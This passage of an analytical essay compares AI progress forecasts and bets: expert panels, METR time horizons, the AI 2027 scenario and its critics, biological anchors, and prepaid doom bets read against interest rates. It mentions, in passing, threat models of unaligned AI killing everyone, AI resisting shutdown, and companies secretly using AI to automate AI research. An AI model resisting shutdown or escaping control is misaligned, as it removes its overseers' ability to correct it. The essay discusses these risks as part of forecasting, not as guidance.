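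Events may thus have brought the groups closer together, which two months of argument in 2023 did not, although the panel had different members and answered different questions. If the groups now expect much the same of the next few years, future benchmark results will give less reason to favour either. Any remaining disagreement about catastrophe would then be closer to the symmetrical case. But group medians can hide disagreements between individuals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Someone looking for a good bet on AI might therefore do better to pair individuals who disagree than to pair camps.

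AI has kept progressing faster than the panel expected. Experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a model had reached just over three hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated progress, although he was more bullish than most of the panel. He forecast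 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Experts on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

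His comparison mostly uses single numbers instead of probabilities, so we can't turn it into likelihood ratios. It may also exaggerate how widespread the error was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The medians for three other benchmarks were also right or fairly close, but the median for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

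Todd's explanation of his mistakes is relevant to the dispute over method because it shows that someone who extends trends must still decide when the trend began and what scale to use. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether to extend the new trend or expect a return to the old one, so he often chose a figure halfway between. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. After changing his mind on both points, he still extended trends but forecast more accurately. He and most other forecasters had also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment, but this favours neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky because both expected the same.

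### Whether people would change their minds as they said

A bet pays out on events, but the value of a crux depends on people's predictions of their own future opinions, which may be unreliable. In 2023, for example, one question asked about AI accidents that kill growing numbers of people. In quick forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37% if such accidents happened and 23% if they didn't. In the version that received an hour's thought, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the accidents now implied a lower risk. The organisers had tightened the question in between, and people may have reasoned that survivors of an early disaster would be more careful. Still, a measure that can change direction between two similar questions is a rough guide to what would change people's minds.

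Participants could also interpret the condition differently. A new safety law might itself reduce risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to make politicians act. Most people seem to have included this indirect evidence, so their answers don't show whether they thought the law would help. Asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried participant might imagine one defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless one that meets the description only on a technicality.

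The organisers also asked about only one event at a time. A sceptic who would barely change their forecast after any single bad sign might change it a lot after ten, but nobody recorded how much. The 5% is therefore an estimate for one question, and a decade of evidence could close much more of the gap, or widen it.

Most of the questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute will learn which group forecast better over seven years. That is a long time in this field. The average question in one large superforecasting project stayed open for 214 days, and most research on such forecasts covers two years or less. The institute leaves open how much a win in 2030 should count towards the risk estimate for 2100. It could run a more modest test by asking the same 22 people for their estimates again and checking whether they had changed their estimates by the amounts they predicted.

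AI may make the search for cruxes much cheaper before then. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Such systems could assess far more than 250 candidate questions. But a search for cruxes needs conditional forecasts, and after talking to people at the institute, Alexander listed these first among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

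## Forecasting models that fit the same data and diverge later

The participants in these projects gave probabilities without having to show every step of their reasoning. Other forecasters write their reasoning as a model, with a few measured quantities, a rule for how those quantities grow, and a level at which AGI arrives. Two people who disagree about such a model can find the exact step in dispute and calculate how soon their forecasts will differ noticeably.

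### One measurement, two curves

METR summarises an AI model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the rate is 50%.

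Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It will complete half of all one-hour tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is therefore 15 minutes.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Alice and Bob accept both facts. Alice assumes that every doubling will take seven months, so after 20 months she expects a horizon of 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours. Bob assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first takes 7 months, the next 6.3, and so on. The time he allows for n doublings is

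7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

After 20 months this gives about 3.2 doublings, or 9.1 hours. But the doublings can never take more than 70 months in total, however many we add, so Bob's curve becomes infinite in January 2031.

| Months after March 2025 | Alice's horizon | Bob's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 40 | 52 hours | 264 hours |
| 60 | 380 hours | 363,000 hours |
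| 70 | 1,024 hours | infinite |

Bob's final date depends only on the seven months and the 10%, so it would be the same if the horizon in March 2025 had been one second.

At 20 months the two forecasts differ by less than the known errors in the measurement. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting procedure that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, enough to reduce Bob's forecast of 9.1 hours to about Alice's 7.2. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a measurement is typically off by a factor of two, one taken at 20 months will provide on average only 0.08 bits of evidence for whichever forecaster is right.

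Twenty months after March 2025, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks make the comparison with the original one-hour horizon somewhat loose, but both forecasts were clearly too low. Bob's forecast was closer, and with the same typical error he would gain 0.8 bits on Alice.

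Both can now refit their curves. Alice still assumes a constant doubling time but shortens it to 4.2 months. Bob still assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, but now starts from 5.1 months. Both new curves pass exactly through one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026. By November 2026, doublings take 4.2 months on Alice's curve and 3.2 on Bob's, and METR's figure lies between the two. For July 2028, Alice expects about 730 hours, or just over four months of full-time work. Bob expects 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen years of full-time work, and his curve becomes infinite in mid-2029.

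A third forecaster could assume that each doubling takes only 2% less time than the one before. The resulting curve passes through the same two points and becomes infinite in 2043. It gives about 1,030 hours for July 2028, which would be hard to distinguish from Alice's 730. The 2025 forecasts have failed, but the choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time is still open, much like the choice between green and grue.

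The measurements in between don't settle the question. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks like Bob's curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The 3.6 months METR reported in November is about 110 days. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, so the rise from 89 to 110 may not reflect a real slowdown, but Bob wouldn't expect a rise. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributed the speed-up in the January data to companies spending much more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing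 power.

Even the unit of measurement can change the shape of the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An AI that improves at a steady rate will therefore seem to speed up as its time horizon crosses that range. This may explain some of the earlier acceleration, but not the growth in time horizons from one hour to 27 hours.

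Alice and Bob could still make a useful bet. For September 2027, Alice's refitted curve gives 140 hours and Bob's gives 360, so a measurement with the same typical error would provide 1.3 bits of evidence on average. Later measurements should in principle be far more informative, but nobody can time people on tasks that take thirteen years. Horizons are already hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought that was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on different tasks.

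### *AI 2027* and its critics

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Bob's rule comes from one of the models behind it, which gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters had noticed that growth seemed to be speeding up. They also argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. And an AGI that can do everything people do has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches.

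In June, the computational physicist titotal (2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that such a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a demonstrated fit with past data, and that the accelerating curve had neither. Several curves fitted the few historical points, so the modelers had assumed the acceleration rather than inferred it from the data. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had independently become suspicious of the accelerating curve and set its probability to nearly zero when trying out the code.

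Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, checked titotal's critique before publication and released an updated model, though titotal thought most objections still applied. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people see and improve the reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute was about how closely a forecasting model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match.

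The critique was right that the data from early 2025 didn't favour acceleration, but they didn't favour a constant doubling time either. Setting the probability of acceleration to zero is therefore also an assumption, and Alice's original curve shows how large an error it would have caused. With evidence this weak, it was reasonable to give weight to both shapes, and the weights had to come from arguments like the one about one-year projects.

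The scenario soon seemed to be failing. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. In the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve, which reached four hours at 80% success by the end of the year. The commenter could not see how any model would reach that, and none did. But by May 2026 METR had measured just over three hours at 80%. The curve had overestimated progress in 2025, but that did not mean growth would stay slow.

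### Four revisions in a year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and by August to 70–90%. Because the scenario contained so many dated numbers, they could grade it without reconstructing what they had meant, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had to do.

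In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of METR's new data. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need (at 80% success) from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, that judgement alone moves the date more than six months earlier.

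By August the authors had largely accepted that time horizons were a poor basis for the forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreement about acceleration can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

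log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the answer would be 18 months. Acceleration matters much less here because only about four doublings remain. To get from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours, Alice's first curve needs 77 months and Bob's needs 48.

But uplift is difficult to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average. The same calculation gives 38 months starting from 1.1 and 13 months starting from 4. Lifland and colleagues replaced an argument about the shape of the curve with one about the present value of uplift, which better measurements could resolve before AGI.

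In November, after examining Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated something close to this. It judged that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this below 4%.

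They responded partly by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers was February 2027. This is a correct way to update if the model is sound. But an outcome with a probability below 4% also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case there is little reason to trust the few simulated futures that happened to match. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters all now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027.

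Outsiders can't fully check the estimate that prompted the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Another critic, Naam (2026), thinks all these forecasts extrapolate the wrong quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean that real-work horizons reached any given level only 18 months after benchmark horizons did. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026,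 so the delay may be much longer. This challenges *AI 2027* more seriously than the choice between two curves does, because even an infinite horizon on well-defined tasks would not guarantee AGI.

### What rival forecasters agreed on

The same month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity and the internet did, and people to remain in control. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits to how fast AI can improve.

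Members of both camps met at a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans. They think AI may outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI.

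The two groups disagree about what happens next. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research.

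Kapoor and Narayanan say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also quote an earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly builds better versions of itself. High benchmark scores would not change their view much, because they think such scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real jobs. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks, including one that METR draws tasks from, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. It gives no comparable sign that would refute its own view, but a decade without strong AGI would count against it.

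The people who wrote the statement mostly agreed about which outcomes were likely, not about how likely they were, so their forecasts were less symmetric than the statement suggests. All of them said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and the *AI 2027* team say in the statement that they agree "only barely". Suppose Kokotajlo gave strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, and Narayanan gave it 2%. If it arrives by then, the likelihood ratio will be 20 in Kokotajlo's favour, and if it doesn't, 1.6 in Narayanan's. They could have bet on a difference like this, but they overlooked it because they used the word "probably" for both forecasts.

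One of their shared predictions already looks doubtful. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI solved hundreds of well-known problems in mathematics, though often with human guidance. If both camps had been equally confident, this would favour neither. Since *AI 2027* was probably less confident, it should count slightly in that paper's favour.

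A year later the two camps have a clear near-term disagreement. The *AI 2027* group now gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably give it a few per cent at most. If the two probabilities are 50% and 2%, the absence of such AI by 2028 would favour Kapoor and Narayanan by about one bit of evidence, and its arrival would favour the *AI 2027* group by 4.6 bits. The two camps had promised in their statement to develop measures that would distinguish between their two futures. One side has since changed its mind, and the resulting disagreement provides such a measure, although a pause in AI development would make it useless.

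### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 estimate of when transformative AI would arrive was the most influential AGI forecast of the early 2020s. It also extended measured trends, but it depended on a further assumption about the human brain. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the method. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power. She then projected when such training would become affordable as chips got cheaper, companies spent more and researchers found more efficient algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

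Unlike the price of chips or the amount of computation in a training run, the amount of computation AGI needs can't yet be measured, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, called anchors. One was based on the brain and the length of the tasks an AI must learn to plan. Another counted all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 operations, compared with about 10^23 for GPT-3.

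Yudkowsky attacked this link in 2021. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. He thought the same was true of computation, because the amount an AI needs depends on how it works, and a new approach can reduce that amount enormously. According to the archived summary *Bio Anchors*, he considered unpredictable shifts of this kind more realistic than gradual progress in algorithms, and therefore expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. Cotra had allowed for other routes to AGI, but argued that the date at which brute training becomes affordable could still be a reasonable median.

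In February 2026 Alexander, who had helped to write *AI 2027*, looked back at Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then most forecasts of AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander concluded that one input caused most of the forecast's error. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and assumed that progress towards AGI would be slower. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard, new tasks than on old ones like AlexNet's.

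Cotra's estimates implied that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. If we assume constant growth rates, we can use that distance to calculate how much each error matters.

| Estimates used | Growth per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
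|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with actual growth in hardware use | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's, with actual growth in efficiency | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Actual growth in both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She had entered a single value for the rate of algorithmic progress instead of a range, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, warned that this made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that a single parameter was responsible, since Cotra had made about five other changes when she later shortened her forecast to 2040.

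Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. The new approach that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and progress has mostly come from more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky's actual prediction was that AGI would come before the 2050s by one route or another, and Alexander thinks this was basically right. So Yudkowsky did better on the speed of progress, and Cotra on its source. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit, arguing that the computation AGI requires was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

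Neither verdict on that link is secure yet. Alexander thinks the anchors have held up because they match how far AI seems to have come and how far it has left to go. With corrected inputs, a later version of the model gives a date of 2030, which he says fits "the current vibes". This shows that the model agrees with other forecasts, but it doesn't test the model against an outcome. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold each year from GPT-3's level in 2020, it reaches 10^35 operations around 2032 and 10^45 around 2041. Two people who accept every measurement in the model can therefore still expect AGI about nine years apart if one thinks it requires 10^35 operations and the other thinks it requires 10^45.

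## Bets on the end of the world itself

Forecasters who agree about everything up to AGI could still bet on AGI itself. But suppose one of them is Yudkowsky, who expects unaligned AI to kill everyone. If he bets $100 at even odds that this will happen by 2030, he loses $100 if the world survives and collects nothing if it doesn't, because everyone will be dead. He should refuse this bet even if he is 99% sure he is right, so we couldn't infer what he believes from his refusal.

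The sceptic can get round this by paying first. The pessimist spends the money before the predicted end, and repays it with a premium if the world survives. Yudkowsky described a version with yearly payments in 2007 and made a simpler bet of this kind in 2017.

### Caplan's $100

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

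Let p be the probability that Yudkowsky gives to losing the world in this way. If he values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, he gains $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), so the bet pays him if p is above 50%. But most people would rather have money sooner. If he discounts the future by 3% a year over the thirteen years, the bet pays him when

100 > 200 × (1 − p) / 1.03^13

which is true if p is above about 27%. The threshold depends heavily on the discount rate.

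| Real discount rate | Value in 2017 of $200 due in 2030 | Bet pays Yudkowsky if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 1% | $176 | 43% |
| 3% | $136 | 27% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| 5.5% | just under $100 | 0% |

Two people can therefore make this bet without disagreeing about AI. Suppose both give the end of the world a 10% chance, but the borrower discounts at 5% and the lender at 2%. The borrower values the expected repayment at about $95 and the lender values it at $139, so both would agree to a $100 loan.

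### A bet or a loan

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. This is a serious objection, because whether the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky depends on the interest rate he could get elsewhere, not on how likely he thinks the end is. If a bank would lend him $100 at 3% above inflation, he would owe it $147 in 2030 instead of the $200 he owes Caplan. He would repay neither if the world ended, so the bank's loan would be better even if he were 99% sure of doom. But if he could borrow only at 8% above inflation, he would owe the bank $272, and Caplan's offer would be better even if he thought AI was perfectly safe.

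The same is true for Caplan, who could have invested his $100 until 2030. The investment and the bet both pay him only if he is alive to collect, so the better choice depends on the rate of return. He wrote that he saw the bet as mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

A pessimist's beliefs should affect how much he borrows in total. A 27% chance of doom over thirteen years is roughly a 2.4% chance each year. That would justify paying about 2.4 percentage points more interest than he otherwise would, which is less than the difference between mortgage and credit card rates.

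The pessimist also has to be able to repay. To be certain of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have needed to set aside $136 in 2017 at 3% interest, more than Caplan gave him. He gains extra spending money only if he plans to raise the repayment later, and then Caplan has to trust him to do so. One reader thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

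Yudkowsky gave a different motive in the comments. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them a bet against AlphaGo in the match he later cited as a surprise to people who think like Hanson, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on the world's survival, and warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". We therefore can't infer from his acceptance that he gave doom by 2030 a probability above 27%, or any other number.

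Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accepted the same terms for larger stakes. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. The money doubles in less than four years instead of thirteen, so the interest rate rises to at least 19% a year. At a 3% discount rate, Colbourn must think doom is at least 44% likely to expect a profit from the bet.

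Colbourn made a similar €10,000 bet with someone else in 2024, and his explanation shows how many other things can affect such a decision. Banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. The other party sent the money to a group campaigning for a pause, and Colbourn thought it would do far more good there immediately than after 2027. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious. Someone with the same beliefs but a steady salary and no wish for publicity might well have refused.

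Caplan adds that anyone who took the prediction seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years, yet he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so. This argument has some force against someone nearly certain of doom within a few years, but much less against someone who gives doom a 30% chance, since that person will most likely survive and have to repay the debt. Lenders also limit how much people can borrow, and a pessimist who mainly wants to prevent the catastrophe may care little about living more lavishly before it.

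Even a bet with perfectly fair terms can provide usable evidence only for the side that expects survival. Suppose a pessimist gives the world a 30% chance of ending by 2030, spread evenly over the thirteen years, and a sceptic gives it practically none. Each year of survival favours the sceptic by 0.03 to 0.05 bits, which adds up to about half a bit by 2030. If the world ends, the evidence for the pessimist is overwhelming, but nobody can use it. Anyone who checks the score will therefore find the sceptic ahead, even if the world really did have a 30% chance of ending. Survival to 2030 is also almost no evidence against a second pessimist who expects the world to end in the 2030s.

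### Bets that survivors can collect

One of Yudkowsky's older bets comes closer to the disputed claim. A reader paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring discounting, he should expect to profit if he thinks the chance of that outcome is below 1%. The outcome would be strong evidence against his theory, and that evidence would be available without waiting for a deadline. But the bet can't give anyone evidence in his favour, because he keeps the $10 until the world ends or the reader wins.

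Other people have bet on economic outcomes that people would survive to settle. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan will pay Karnofsky $5,000 if gross world product, in any year up to 2044, is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky will pay Caplan $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years would take growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky should expect to make money if he thinks these outcomes have more than a one-in-six chance, counting only futures in which both men are alive to settle. Neither pays until the outcome is clear, so the cost of borrowing hardly matters. But $5,000 would mean less to Karnofsky in a world four times as rich, and he couldn't collect if output fell because humanity went extinct.

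The stakes in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) are much larger. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, a bettor who cares only about the money should take MacAskill's side if he gives such growth more than a 20% chance.

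Both bets separate people who expect AI to transform the economy from people who don't. They are less useful for separating Christiano from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary growth until everyone dies, so he has little reason to take MacAskill's side. Growth of 15% would surprise both Moll and Yudkowsky, while growth that stays at 2% until 2033 would favour both of them over someone who expected a boom.

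### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Since a prepaid bet is so similar to a loan, the loan market might itself reveal what people expect from AI. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People save so that they will have more later. If they expect to be dead, saving is pointless, and if they expect to be enormously rich, it is nearly pointless. They will therefore lend less and try to borrow more, which pushes rates up. A standard formula summarises this:

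r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, g is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly people prefer to consume evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow and his co-authors then allowed for uncertainty by using Cotra's probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI, which start at 2% a year and rise to 4%. They assumed that its arrival would lead to extinction in 15% of cases and to 30% annual growth in the rest. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Because the model overestimates rates even without AI, the predicted increase of about three percentage points is more informative than the predicted level. They saw no sign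 of that increase. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. They concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, or they were badly wrong and bonds were overpriced.

Raising the chance that AI turns out to be unaligned from 0% to 100% moves the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After thirteen years of 30% growth, people would be about 30 times richer, and in this model an extra dollar would be worth a thirtieth as much to them. An investor who expects that has almost as little reason to save as one who expects to be dead. The argument also applies equally to a slow takeoff and a fast one. So even if it is correct, we can't use the interest rate to tell whether investors agree with Christiano or with Yudkowsky, only, at most, how soon they expect something transformative.

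The evidence is better for growth than for extinction. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries. For extinction, they had to rely mostly on evidence from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

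Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Christiano has said he did this. The trader profits if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money, as they might in a gradual takeoff. If the world looks normal until it suddenly ends, the trader never collects, much like someone who makes an ordinary bet on doom.

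This also weakens the argument that the market must have the right answer. Informed investors usually correct a wrong price because they expect to profit from doing so. They have less reason to try if the profit would arrive only when they were dead or so rich that they hardly needed it. They could spend more of their own money instead, but one person's spending has no visible effect on a country's interest rate. Chow and colleagues reply that the trade fails only if takeoff is very sudden and markets are very slow to notice it coming. This is true, but Yudkowsky believes takeoff will be close to that sudden, and the forecasting record on AI gives some reason to think markets would be that slow.

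### Bond yields and AI news

More recent work has challenged the link between AI and high rates. The economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The original argument assumes everyone shares in the growth. If the gains go mostly to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to consume less and so want to save more in safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would only dampen the rise in rates, partly because the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices. If Maresca's model is right, rates could be low even when investors confidently expect AGI.

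*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. On the simplest reading of the 2023 argument, yields should have risen.

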